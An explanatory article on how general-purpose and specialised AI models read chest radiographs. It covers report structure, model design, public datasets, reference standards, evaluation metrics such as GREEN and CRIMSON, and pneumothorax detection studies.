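# How reliably general-purpose AI models read chest radiographs, compared with specialised systems

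## Chest radiograph reports and the AI systems that write them

A chest radiograph is an X-ray image of the lungs, the heart and the bones around them. It is fast and cheap and uses little radiation, and doctors worldwide order it first when they suspect chest disease. Chest radiographs account for roughly 30–40% of all X-ray examinations, according to *Chest radiographs and machine learning* (Jones, Buchlak and colleagues, 2021). A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, normally interprets the image and writes a short report for the colleague who ordered the X-ray.

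Since late 2023, the public has been able to upload a chest radiograph to a chatbot and get back text that resembles a radiologist's report. These chatbots run on general-purpose models, which accept text and images on any subject and were not built for radiology. Specialised systems, often much smaller, are trained on large collections of chest radiographs and their reports. How far a doctor could rely on either kind, and how much their reliability differs, depend partly on what the radiograph shows and what the report has to contain.

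### What the film shows and why it is hard to read

For the usual frontal view, the X-rays pass through the chest from back to front, or from front to back if the patient is too ill to stand. Air lets most of the rays through and appears dark, while fluid, muscle and bone absorb more and appear lighter. By convention, the image is shown as if the viewer were facing the patient, so the patient's left lung is on the right. A side view often accompanies the frontal one, but Hyland, Bannur and colleagues (2023) note in *MAIRA-1* that a side view alone does not show the anatomy clearly enough for a full report. Most automated systems work from the frontal view.

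Chest radiographs are hard to read because they flatten a three-dimensional body into a two-dimensional image. Each point in the image adds up everything the ray crossed, so structures overlap. Jones and colleagues report that the ribs and the mediastinum (the heart, great vessels and other tissue between the lungs) obscure up to 40% of the lung. What remains visible can be faint. Hyland and colleagues point out that findings on a chest film are less distinct than objects in an ordinary photograph, and many are slight changes of shade against a background of overlapping structures. *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies* reports that the system tended to miss tuberculosis where the scarring was faint and lay partly behind the collarbones or upper ribs. A shallow breath, a rotated patient or a large body makes the image even harder to read.

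Radiologists also miss findings. *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software* cites a miss rate of 19–22% for lung cancers on chest films, while *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* cites disagreement between radiologists on only 1–3% of films in an everyday mix. These figures are compatible because the miss rate is a share of the cancers present, while the disagreement rate is a share of all films, many of which show little to disagree about.

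Seven findings recur in nearly every test of these systems. Their definitions, except those of cardiomegaly and oedema, follow Bankier's *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging* (2024), a standard vocabulary for chest imaging.

- **Pneumothorax:** air in the pleural space, between the two membranes that cover the lung and line the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. On an upright film a thin curved line marks the edge of the lung; when the patient lies flat the line may not show.
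- **Pleural effusion:** excess fluid in that same space. A small one blunts the sharp angle between ribs and diaphragm, and a large one whitens the lower chest.
- **Lung opacity and consolidation:** an opacity is any area lighter than it should be, whatever the cause. Consolidation is an opacity that arises when fluid or other material replaces the air in the lung's air sacs, as in pneumonia.
- **Cardiomegaly:** an enlarged heart, which radiologists commonly suspect when the heart is more than half as wide as the chest.
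- **Pulmonary oedema:** fluid in the lung tissue or air sacs, often from heart failure. *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part II)* lists blurred vessels and fine lines among its signs.
- **Atelectasis:** partial or complete collapse of lung tissue, which takes up less room and looks whiter than normal lung.
- **Nodule:** a roundish opacity up to 30 mm across. Anything larger is a mass.

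Even cardiomegaly, which is defined by a number, the cardiothoracic ratio, is hard to judge precisely. A front-to-back film magnifies the heart, as *Diagnosing Lung Abnormalities Related to Heart Failure in Chest Radiogram, Lung Ultrasound* explains. *Limitations of cardiothoracic ratio derived from chest radiographs* compared the ratio with magnetic resonance imaging and found that values between 45% and 55% do not reliably indicate heart size. Two competent readers can therefore disagree about cardiomegaly on the same film, and a model marked wrong may still agree with one of them.

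### What a report contains

*Evaluating GPT-4V (GPT-4 with Vision) on Detection of Radiologic Findings* (Zhou, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a short example report for a patient with a cough and no earlier film. Under "findings", the radiologist notes that the tip of a breathing tube is 2 cm from where the windpipe divides, the outline of the heart and mediastinum is within normal limits, both lungs contain opacities, and there is a small effusion on the left. Under "impression", the radiologist writes a single line stating that the opacities are suspicious for pneumonia.

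Most reports have four parts. The indication, or history, gives the reason for the examination; the comparison lists any earlier films; the findings describe the image; and the impression states the conclusion and may recommend a next step. The impression is the hardest part to automate fairly, because it depends on the patient's history and the radiologist's wider knowledge as well as the image, so Hyland and colleagues had their system write only the findings. Other developers chose the impression, or both, and the choice affects scores enough that results for different sections are not comparable.

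Much of a chest radiograph report describes what is absent. If a doctor has just put a line into a large vein near the lung, "no pneumothorax" may be the most useful phrase in the report. But *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports*, a review of six international guidelines, found that only three recommend reporting normal findings. If a report doesn't mention an effusion, the radiologist may have looked and seen none, or may not have thought it worth writing down. Anyone who scores a model against such a report has to decide which to assume.

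References to earlier films cause a different problem. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (2022) searched a large collection of Boston reports for 18 keywords that can refer to a previous examination, such as "unchanged", and found at least one in 76.3% of the reports. This figure somewhat overstates how many reports refer to earlier examinations, since "change" has other uses. Still, a model trained on these reports and then given a single film is likely to write "unchanged" about a patient whose earlier films it never had.

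### From image to text

MAIRA-1, the Microsoft system that Hyland and colleagues describe, is a convenient example because its design is public and typical. It has three components.

The first is a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into numbers. The software shrinks and crops the film to 518 by 518 pixels, and the encoder divides it into 1,369 squares of 14 by 14 pixels. For each square, it computes a long list of numbers that captures the pattern there and its relation to the rest of the image. MAIRA-1's encoder learned to do this from 838,000 chest films.

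A language model cannot use those lists directly. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each also represented as a list of numbers. A second, much smaller network, the adapter, converts the encoder's output into the same format. The system then inserts the resulting image tokens into the prompt, next to an instruction to describe the findings and, if available, the indication for the examination.

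The third component, the language model (in this case Vicuna-7B), writes the report one token at a time. At each step it computes how probable each possible next token is, given the image tokens, the instruction and the text so far, and adds one. During training, the developers adjust the network so that the radiologist's wording becomes more probable.

This procedure favours likely phrases, whether they are likely because of a shadow in the image or because radiologists write them in most reports. The finished text looks the same in either case. Hyland and colleagues acknowledged from the outset that MAIRA-1 would therefore be prone to inventing references to earlier films.

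M4CXR, a Korean system, has the same three parts. Its adapter also reduces the number of image tokens so that the model can handle several films at once. *Comparative Analysis of M4CXR, an LLM-Based Chest X-Ray Report Generation Model* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the design and compares the system with GPT-4o. One of the paper's five authors works for Deepnoid, the company that makes M4CXR.

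### The kinds of system

The oldest systems still in wide use are classifiers, which return a probability for each finding on a fixed list. The user or the manufacturer sets the threshold above which a finding counts as present. Early classifiers covered a single finding, and Jones and colleagues describe later ones that cover 14, 72 and 124. Across its 124 findings, the largest reached an average area under the curve of 0.956, against 0.713 for radiologists. That measure is the chance of ranking a random film with the finding above a random film without it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The test took place outside clinical practice, and the review that reports it has ties to the product. Its authors include Jarrel Seah, who led the work on the model, and their affiliations include the companies Annalise.ai and Harrison.ai. A classifier can be very good at detecting the findings on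 its list, but it cannot mention any others or draft the report.

Specialised report generators learn from radiographs paired with reports. Examples include MAIRA-1, its successor MAIRA-2, M4CXR, LLaVA-Rad and Harrison.Rad, which also covers mammograms and plain films of the rest of the body. Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, put Harrison.Rad's training set at about 6.5 million studies (a study is one examination, which may include several images). Its newest version also accepts earlier films and clinical history, which MAIRA-1 lacked or had only in part. The technical report comes from the vendor, Harrison.ai, and the model has no clearance for clinical use.

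Medical generalist models fall between general-purpose and specialised systems. Developers adapt a broad model to many kinds of medical image and text, including chest films. The usual examples are Google's Med-PaLM M, which also handles genomic data, and the openly released MedGemma.

General-purpose models had no such preparation. OpenAI trained GPT-4V, the first relevant one, on text and images from the internet and licensed sources, then refined it using human ratings of its answers. The internet contains plenty of medical writing, so such a model can use radiology vocabulary and produce a fluent, properly laid out report, but this does not ensure that it identifies the right shadows. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that testers found inconsistent answers about medical images and confusion of left and right, and it declares the model unfit for any medical function.

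### Model versions and the lag in testing

That document dates from September 2023. GPT-4o, which appears in a large share of the published comparisons, followed in May 2024 (TechBriefly, *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 that November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users*. By December 2026 the leading general-purpose models were OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

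General-purpose models go out of date while the researchers testing them collect films, recruit radiologists to judge the output and get through peer review. Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-4V in October 2023 and published in 2024, which is quick. Mall and colleagues cite a reader study from 2026 in which the general-purpose model was still Gemini 2.5. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was withdrawn from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though software developers could still use it, and that GPT-5.1 was withdrawn on 11 March. A poor score for GPT-4o is solid evidence about that model but much weaker evidence about one two generations later. Specialised systems also change, though less often, so an old comparison may be out of date for both kinds of system.

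### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 films show a pneumothorax, a prevalence of 5%. A system flags 40 of those 50 films and 95 of the other 950. Its sensitivity, the share of films with a pneumothorax that it flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its specificity, the share of films without a pneumothorax that it does not flag, is 855 out of 950, or 90%.

Of the 135 films the system flagged, only 40 contain a pneumothorax, about 30%. This share is called the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on prevalence. If half the films in a test set showed a pneumothorax, 89% of the same system's flags would be right. Plain accuracy can be even more misleading, because a program that always answered "no pneumothorax" would be correct on 95% of the hospital's films but miss every case. Many published test sets contain far more disease than a hospital sees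 on a normal working day, so their prevalence is worth checking first.

Lowering a classifier's threshold raises its sensitivity but reduces its specificity. A written report has no threshold to adjust, and it is also harder to score. For the film with the breathing tube, GPT-4V listed five findings, and Zhou and colleagues counted two of them as matches to the four in their reference, giving a positive predictive value of 0.4 and a sensitivity of 0.5. One of the two matches was the pleural effusion, which GPT-4V had placed on the right and the radiologist on the left. It counted because findings were matched by diagnosis code, regardless of side. Specificity has no obvious meaning here, because a free list of findings has no fixed number of absences to get right.

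### The public collections of films

Three collections supply much of the material for training and testing. MIMIC-CXR holds 227,835 studies with their reports, from 65,379 patients at one Boston hospital (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019, *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*). CheXpert has 223,458 films from 64,925 patients. A rule-based program extracted labels for 14 findings from the reports, and radiologists labelled only the small validation and test sets by hand (*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*). ReXGradient-160K, the newest and most varied of the three, has 160,000 studies from 109,487 patients at 79 American sites. Zhang, Acosta and colleagues held back a further 10,000 studies as a private test set (2025, *ReXGradient-160K*).

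How well a score generalises depends partly on where the test films come from. A specialised system trained on MIMIC-CXR has an advantage when tested on other MIMIC-CXR films, because both sets come from the same hospital, with the same scanners, patients and reporting style. A general-purpose model has had no comparable chance to learn that style. Testing on the private ReXGradient films removes part of this advantage. It also makes it less likely that a model saw the test reports during training, as it may well have with reports that have been online for years.

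## Fixing the truth and counting report errors

To judge whether a model misread a film, researchers first have to decide what the film shows. They take this reference standard from one of four sources: the radiologist's original report, labels that software extracts from that report, a fresh reading by a panel of radiologists, or a CT scan from the same day. CT (computed tomography) produces cross-sectional images, so it avoids the overlap that makes plain films hard to read. Each source has its own errors, and a model's measured accuracy can change considerably depending on which one a study uses.

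### The original report and the labels taken from it

The original report is already available, since every archived film comes with one. But radiologists write for the doctor who ordered the film and leave out what that doctor does not need. In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports*, Olatunji, Yao and colleagues (2019) had one group of radiologists label 1,000 chest studies from the images alone and another group label them from the reports alone. The image readers marked cardiomegaly in 121 studies and the report readers in 37. In 239 studies, the image readers saw something abnormal but the report was labelled normal. Most disagreements concerned findings that needed no action, such as a medical device, an unchanged shadow or age-related wear in the spine.

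If a study treats any finding the report doesn't mention as absent, a model that correctly mentions an enlarged heart is marked down for inventing it when the report left it out. This can happen often. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) compared two sets of labels for 500 CheXpert studies, one from five radiologists who voted on the images and one from another radiologist who read only the impression section of the reports. The panel saw cardiomegaly in 151 studies, and the report label was negative in 101 of those. Some of these films came from intensive care, where patients have repeated films and radiologists often mention an enlarged heart only if something has changed. In other cases the reporting radiologist had mentioned it under "findings" but not in the impression.

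The software that extracts labels from reports also makes errors. The CheXpert labeller, the rule-based program behind the labels in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, marks each condition as positive, negative or uncertain, or leaves it blank if the report does not mention it. Researchers usually convert the blanks to negatives. When Olatunji and colleagues ran the labeller on their 1,000 reports, it found cardiomegaly in 240 of them, but radiologists reading the same reports agreed with only 13% of those labels. Negation and hedging cause much of the error. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a lymphoma patient's report that ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", for which the labeller recorded pneumonia as present. Two radiologists who checked a sample of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert films for the same paper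 also found substantial disagreement with the public labels.

### Panels and CT scans

A panel of radiologists avoids these problems by going back to the image, but it usually has no other information. In 65 of the 500 CheXpert studies, the report was positive for pleural effusion but the panel's vote was negative, and the same happened for oedema in 49. Jain and colleagues explain that the reporting radiologists often had earlier films, so they could write "decreased" or "trace residual" about fluid that was too faint to identify from one image. The panel is therefore the fairer reference for a model that gets a single film, but the report is fairer if the model also gets earlier films and the patient's history. Panels are also expensive, so they label hundreds of films rather than hundreds of thousands.

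CT can settle many disputes that radiologists cannot settle from the radiograph. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025) used it in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*. Their study included 478 patients who came to a Seoul emergency department with fever or respiratory symptoms and had a frontal radiograph and a chest CT on the same day. Radiologists checked each CT scan for 15 abnormalities, including nodules as small as 4 mm.

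But CT also shows disease that no one could see on the film. Ten patients had miliary nodules, which are tiny and scattered through both lungs, and none of the five report generators in the study mentioned them. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their sensitivities may be too low for this reason. A sensitivity measured against CT therefore means little without results from radiologists reading the same films, which this study included. The patients are also unusual, because doctors do not send everyone with a cough for a CT. In this group, 42% had a pleural effusion. And because the systems write free text, Lim and colleagues still needed a labelling program to identify the findings in each report, so labelling errors can affect the results even when the reference is a scan.

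### Scores that radiologists give

Once a study has a reference, the simplest way to score a report is to have a radiologist grade it. Many studies use RADPEER, which the American College of Radiology (ACR) created for radiologists to check each other's work. The levels below follow ACR's *Radpeer Data Dictionary*.

| Score | Second reader's judgement | Likely to matter clinically |
|---|---|---|
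| 1 | Agrees with the report | – |
| 2a | Understandable miss | No |
| 2b | Understandable miss | Yes |
| 3a | Readers should get this right most of the time | No |
| 3b | Readers should get this right most of the time | Yes |

Studies of report generators usually give the share of reports that score 3b, or 2b and 3b together. Both figures depend heavily on who is scoring. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, 21 specialists rated the same discrepancies on an older, four-level version of the scale. Their kappa was 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In 20 cases they did not even agree that there was a discrepancy. If one study reports a 3b rate of 15% and another reports 25%, the difference may therefore reflect only stricter readers. Comparisons within a study are safer if the same readers score every report without knowing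 who or what wrote it, as in the study by Lim and colleagues.

A report's RADPEER score also has little to do with how usable the report is. Lim and colleagues observed that a long report listing every structure can score well and still be tiresome to read, so they added a four-point scale of clinical acceptability. A report scores 1 if it gets an important abnormality wrong, 2 if it needs major revision, 3 if it needs minor revision and 4 if a radiologist could use it unchanged. Their standard criterion accepts scores of 3 and 4, while the stringent criterion accepts only 4.

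Under the same blinded scoring, 74.3% of the reports by the hospital's own radiologists were acceptable on the standard criterion and 43.5% on the stringent one. An acceptability rate of 60% could therefore be worse than a radiologist's or much better, depending on which criterion the study used.

### Precision, recall and F1

Radiologists' time is expensive, so most published scores come from software that compares the generated report with a reference report. Many of these scores are calculated from the numbers of true positives (findings in both reports), false positives (findings only in the generated report) and false negatives (findings only in the reference report).

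Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is another name for positive predictive value, and recall for sensitivity. F1 combines them and is high only when both are.

Suppose the reference lists a right pleural effusion, cardiomegaly and atelectasis at the base of the left lung. Report A names the effusion and the cardiomegaly, misses the atelectasis and adds a pneumothorax that is not there. It has two true positives, one false positive and one false negative, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. Report B names only the effusion. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.33 and its F1 is 0.5.

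Report A has the higher F1 score. But a doctor who believes report A may insert a chest drain in a patient with no pneumothorax, while report B leaves out an enlarged heart and a partly collapsed area of lung. F1 doesn't reflect this difference because it counts all findings equally.

The reference standard also limits how high F1 can go. F1 stays the same if the two sets of labels swap places, so the comparison between panel and reports in *VisualCheXbert* can be used to estimate how a model that matched the five-radiologist panel on every film would score against the reports. Its F1 would be at most 0.42 to 0.46 for cardiomegaly, depending on how one counts the uncertain labels, and at most 0.71 for pleural effusion.

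### What the automatic scores compare

The oldest scores come from machine translation and text summarisation. BLEU measures how many of the generated report's words and short phrases also occur in the reference, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts share in the same order. Neither measures meaning. *FineRadScore* (Huang, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "there is a focal lesion" scored against "there is no focal lesion". Four of the five words match, so the simplest form of BLEU comes to 0.8 even though the sentences contradict each other. BERTScore compares a language model's numerical representations of the words instead of requiring exact matches, so it gives more credit for synonyms but still handles negation poorly.

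CheXbert F1 compares the findings in two reports. The CheXbert program labels both reports for the same 14 categories, and the score is the F1 between the two sets of labels. It ignores findings outside those categories and the side of the body, so report A would score the same if it had put the effusion on the left. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* reports micro and macro averages of the score, each over all 14 categories and over the five most common. The micro average pools every decision, so common findings dominate it. The macro average is the mean of the F1 scores for each finding, so a rare pneumothorax has as much weight as a common effusion. The paper also uses a second labeller because CheXbert performed unevenly on one of the study's datasets.

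RadGraph F1 compares entities and relations that a program extracts from each report, rather than a fixed list of findings. Entities are observations, such as "opacity", or anatomy, such as "left base", and relations link them. An entity matches only if both the word and its type agree. According to *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering (2024)*, the software computes one F1 for entities and another for relations, then averages the two. This method covers location and unusual findings, but it gives paraphrases lower scores, and wrongly reporting a finding as present or absent changes only one or two of many matches.

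RadCliQ combines BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert and RadGraph into a single estimate of how many errors radiologists would count, so a lower score is better. Some leaderboards report its inverse, for which higher is better. Huang and colleagues describe RadCliQ as the score that earlier work had found closest to radiologists' opinions. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, got a very different result using the same radiologists' annotations. They split the reports into four groups, and in most of them RadCliQ's rankings agreed less with the radiologists' than rankings based on plain word overlap did. While these findings conflict, RadCliQ alone is not enough to support a conclusion.

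### A right and a wrong report with similar scores

Mall and colleagues illustrate these scores with a real film. The reference report describes consolidation at the base of the right lung, a small right pleural effusion, another opacity on the left and old rib fractures. An extended version of their own model, Harrison.Rad 1.5, reported the consolidation, the effusion and the fractures, but placed effusions on both sides. A clinician judged that report acceptable. MedGemma-27B reported diffuse opacities in both lungs and ruled out any effusion, and the clinician judged its report unacceptable.

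| Score | Acceptable report | Unacceptable report |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.855 | 0.843 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.199 | 0.187 |
| BLEU | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.624 | 0.461 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.184 | 0.017 |

Mall and colleagues conclude that none of the conventional scores reliably separates a correct report from a wrong one, but their results support a narrower claim. All five scores rank the correct report above the wrong one, and RadGraph F1 is about ten times higher for the correct report. The word-based scores and BERTScore barely differ between the two. BERTScore's scale is also misleading because its values here start far above zero. A refusal to answer about a different film, "Cannot be determined from this image," scored 0.819.

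RadGraph fails on a neck film, where MedGemma-27B gave the correct diagnosis, "Cervical spondylosis", but scored zero on RadGraph F1, BLEU and ROUGE-L because the reference described the same disease at length in other words. A vendor hand-picked these cases when introducing its own score, so they show how the metrics can fail but not how often.

The vendor's alternative, the Findings-Diagnosis score, matches synonyms and gives no credit to a report that contradicts the reference. It still penalises correct answers for their wording, though to a lesser degree. Mall's *Fluent but wrong* describes a film on which a stent in the gullet had "migrated". Harrison.Rad 1.5 answered that the stent had slipped from its original position into the stomach, and the score counted this as wrong because the answer didn't include the word "migrated".

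### Language models as judges

A language model can read both reports and list the errors, which gets round the problem of wording. GREEN, the most widely used judge of this kind, sorts errors into six types: a false finding, a missed finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier film that the reference does not make, and a missing comparison that the reference does make. It also decides whether each error is clinically significant, meaning that it could change what a doctor does. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, define the score as

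GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

and set it to zero if nothing matches. If the judge considers every error in the worked example significant, report A gets 2/4, or 0.5, and report B gets 1/3, or 0.33. If it considers the missed cardiomegaly and atelectasis insignificant, report A gets 0.67 and report B gets a perfect 1. The ranking depends on a judgement about clinical importance that the language model makes case by case.

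FineRadScore uses a language model to find the smallest set of line-by-line corrections that would turn the generated report into the reference, and to grade the severity of each. This also gives a rough idea of how much editing a radiologist would need to do. *Towards a clinically accessible radiology foundation model (2024)*, which introduced LLaVA-Rad, uses its own GPT-4-based judge, CheXprompt.

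Baharoon and colleagues go further by weighting each finding. In their score, CRIMSON, an urgent finding counts 1, a non-urgent finding that changes treatment counts 0.5, a minor finding counts 0.25 and an expected sign of age counts 0. If all the details of the matched findings are right, the score is the weight of the correct findings minus the weight of the false ones, divided by the total weight of the findings in the reference. Suppose the three true findings in the worked example weigh 0.5 each and the pneumothorax weighs 1. Report A then scores (1 − 1)/1.5, or 0, the same as a report that lists no abnormalities. Report B scores higher, at 0.5/1.5, or 0.33.

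The usual test of these judges is ReXVal, a set of 200 pairs of reports in which six radiologists counted the errors. Ostmeier and colleagues found that the radiologists' counts of significant errors differed from one another by 0.83 per report on average, and that GREEN's counts differed from the radiologists' by 1.02. That is close to the best any score could do. *RadMatch (2026)*, which introduces a newer metric, notes that judges built on language models now agree best with radiologists' assessments.

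ReXVal tests metrics only on reports written by radiologists, which its makers retrieved from MIMIC-CXR because one metric or another rated them closest to the reference. It therefore doesn't show whether a metric can reliably score a general-purpose chatbot's three-paragraph answer. It is also unclear how much better CRIMSON is than GREEN. In a test of clinical judgement, CRIMSON got all 30 cases right, compared with 10 for GREEN and 4 for BLEU, but the team that developed CRIMSON also designed the test. On ReXVal, the main CRIMSON and GREEN scores rank reports about equally well.

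Judges also make systematic errors. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation (2026)* found that most of the judges it tested counted too many errors in reports with fewer than six and too few in reports with more, which makes good and bad reports look more alike than they are. When the researchers removed several findings from a report, every judge undercounted the omissions, which favours systems that write little. *Beyond Scalar Scores (2026)* cites evidence that judges penalise differences of style too heavily, which would hurt a general-purpose model that has never learned a hospital's way of writing. Mall reports that RadFact, a judge that checks each sentence of one report against the other, still gave a perfect score after someone changed "lytic" (bone is being destroyed) to "sclerotic" (bone has become denser) in a spine report.

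Because the metrics have many different flaws, a model's rank often depends on which one is used. Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved*, used eight metrics to score 24 models on 10,000 private ReXGradient studies. GPT-4V, the only general-purpose model among them, came 23rd on BLEU, 22nd on FineRadScore and 10th on GREEN, so it could be made to look nearly useless or respectable by choosing a different metric.

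### What studies mean by "hallucination"

The word "hallucination" causes similar confusion because researchers use it for different errors. Lim and colleagues count only information that a single frontal film cannot supply: a reference to a side view, to the patient's history or to an earlier film, or a measurement the system could not have made. They class an invented pneumothorax as a false positive, not a hallucination. Eun Kyoung Hong, a thoracic radiologist at Stanford, gives a similar definition in *AI and Chest X-Rays*, an interview published by the Radiological Society of North America. She uses the word for a mention of something that was not in the model's input, such as an earlier examination that never took place. Baharoon and colleagues use it for an abnormality that appears in the generated report but not in the reference, which Lim and colleagues exclude.

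*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) has the broadest definition of hallucination, with eight categories that include invented findings, wrong locations, faulty reasoning and omissions. Its main figure comes from a keyword search that compares each answer with CheXpert labels and counts it as hallucinated if it invents or omits at least one finding.

Neither report A nor report B in the worked example contains a hallucination under Lim and colleagues' definition, but both do under Wang and Li's, report B only because of omissions. If report B had called the effusion "unchanged", Lim and colleagues would have counted that as a hallucination, but the keyword search would have ignored it.

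The published rates differ accordingly. Lim and colleagues found hallucinations in 0.3% of assessments of reports from AIRead, a specialised report generator, and in 5.4% to 17.4% of those for the other four systems. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with AIRead's maker, Soombit.ai. Wang and Li found hallucinations in about 71% of answers from both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. A reader comparing 0.3% with 71% might conclude that the specialised system was more than 200 times as reliable.

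The tasks differed as well as the definitions. AIRead wrote a report for each film, while a third of the general-purpose models' answers responded to a request for possible diagnoses, which invites speculation. The reference standards also differed. Lim and colleagues asked three radiologists to judge each report, whereas Wang and Li relied on labels extracted from the original reports, which leave some findings out. If GPT-5.1 correctly noticed an enlarged heart that the radiologist had not mentioned, the keyword search would have counted it as a fabrication.

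## Testing whether general-purpose models detect single findings and devices

Asking about one finding at a time removes much of this ambiguity. If researchers ask whether a film shows a pneumothorax, the answer is yes or no, and they don't have to decide how to score a paragraph of prose. They can then easily calculate sensitivity and specificity, provided they include films both with and without the finding, though some studies included only films with it.

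### Early results with GPT-4V and GPT-4o

In October 2023, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4V to list the findings on 90 films, with diagnosis codes, and compared its tables with those radiologists had agreed on. Half the films came from each of two public collections. On average, the model listed 5.8% of the radiologists' findings with the same code for one collection and 16.8% for the other. When the side of the body also had to match, the figures fell to 3.5% and 4.9%. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the first two figures to 10.4% and 37.1%, although Zhou and colleagues caution that the model may reuse codes from the examples. Requiring the same code is strict, because a model can recognise a shadow and pick a neighbouring code. But GPT-4V also listed far fewer findings than the radiologists, 246 against 481, and breathing tubes and central venous catheters were among those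 it missed most often.

The same model did better on X-rays in *Assessing GPT-4 multimodal performance in radiological image analysis*, which used 230 images collected over one week in an emergency department. GPT-4V identified the abnormality in 34 of 51 X-rays (67%), but only 36 of 99 CT scans and 6 of 66 ultrasound images. The researchers, led by Dana Brin, later gave GPT-5 the same 230 images. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast on clinical readiness of ChatGPT-5*, its accuracy on X-rays was 67.9%, a difference of one or two X-rays. The share of X-rays with at least one finding that the researchers classed as hallucinated rose from 19.6% to 26.4%, or about four more X-rays.

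In *The Accuracy of ChatGPT-4o in Interpreting Chest and Abdominal X-Ray Images*, Lacaita, Galijasevic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 257 chest X-rays from Radiopaedia, a public teaching site, and asked "What is going on?" The model named the abnormality in 170 of them (66%). It detected every case of pulmonary oedema, 90% of tumours, 74% of pneumonias, 73% of enlarged hearts and 70% of pleural effusions, but only 21 of 51 pneumothoraces (41%) and none of the rib fractures.

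These rates probably overstate GPT-4o's ability. Lacaita and colleagues favoured films with clear signs, such as tumours larger than 3 cm, and counted an answer as correct even if it mentioned the diagnosis only as one vague possibility. Radiopaedia also publishes its cases with their diagnoses, so some of them may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

GPT-4o did much worse on another set of films with obvious findings. *Limitations in Chest X-Ray Interpretation by Vision-Capable Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on 217 films that each showed one typical abnormality or device, and on 30 normal films, all chosen by two lung specialists. The prompt was "Please describe the image." GPT-4o described all 30 normal films as normal. It gave the correct diagnosis and side for only 26 of the other 217, and a partly correct description for another 44, including 21 in which it confused left and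 right. It did not mention any of the 20 enlarged hearts.

The wording of the prompts may explain part of the difference between the two studies. "What is going on?" calls for a diagnosis, while a model asked for a description can leave out the heart without saying anything false. GPT-4o's perfect score on normal films is also less impressive because it overlooked most abnormalities in the same test.

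### Pneumothorax and false alarms

Researchers test pneumothorax more than any other single finding, because a large one can kill within hours and a small one is easy to miss. Bulut, Akkan Öz and colleagues (2025), in *New frontiers in radiologic interpretation*, collected radiographs from 172 emergency patients in Turkey with a pneumothorax confirmed by CT. They told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 that the patient was short of breath or had chest pain, and had each model read each radiograph on three different days. In patients over 12, they counted a pneumothorax as large if the gap above the top of the lung was at least 3 cm.

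| Patients and criterion | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 12, right all three times | 69.6% | 57.4% | 64.9% |
| Over 12, right at least once | 98.0% | 66.2% | 89.2% |
| Over 12, large, right all three times | 81.6% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Over 12, small, right all three times | 42.2% | 51.1% | 71.1% |
| 12 or under, right all three times | 20.8% | 20.8% | 12.5% |

The last row covers only 24 children, so 20.8% is five of them. GPT-4o did clearly worse on small pneumothoraces than on large ones, but Claude 3.5 did, if anything, better on the small ones. Every patient in the study had a pneumothorax, so we cannot tell whether Claude recognised them or simply answered "pneumothorax" often. The study also cannot measure false alarms, and a program that answered "pneumothorax" for every image would have scored 100% in every row.

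*Evaluating AI Models for Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (Chetla, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose models on 2,000 films from a public collection in which radiologists had marked each pneumothorax. Half the films showed a pneumothorax. The other half were either normal or showed different lung problems. The prompt presented the task as a board exam question, listed the signs to look for and allowed only 0 or 1 as an answer. GPT-4o found 571 of the 1,000 pneumothoraces and raised 290 false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 879 but raised 725 false alarms, so it reported a pneumothorax on about four in five films.

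Half of these films showed a pneumothorax, so GPT-4o was right about two thirds of the time when it reported one. The results below apply the error rates Chetla and colleagues measured to 1,000 films from a hypothetical hospital where only 5% of films show a pneumothorax.

| Per 1,000 films, 50 with a pneumothorax | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothoraces found | 29 | 44 |
| Pneumothoraces missed | 21 | 6 |
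| False alarms | 276 | 689 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 9% | 6% |

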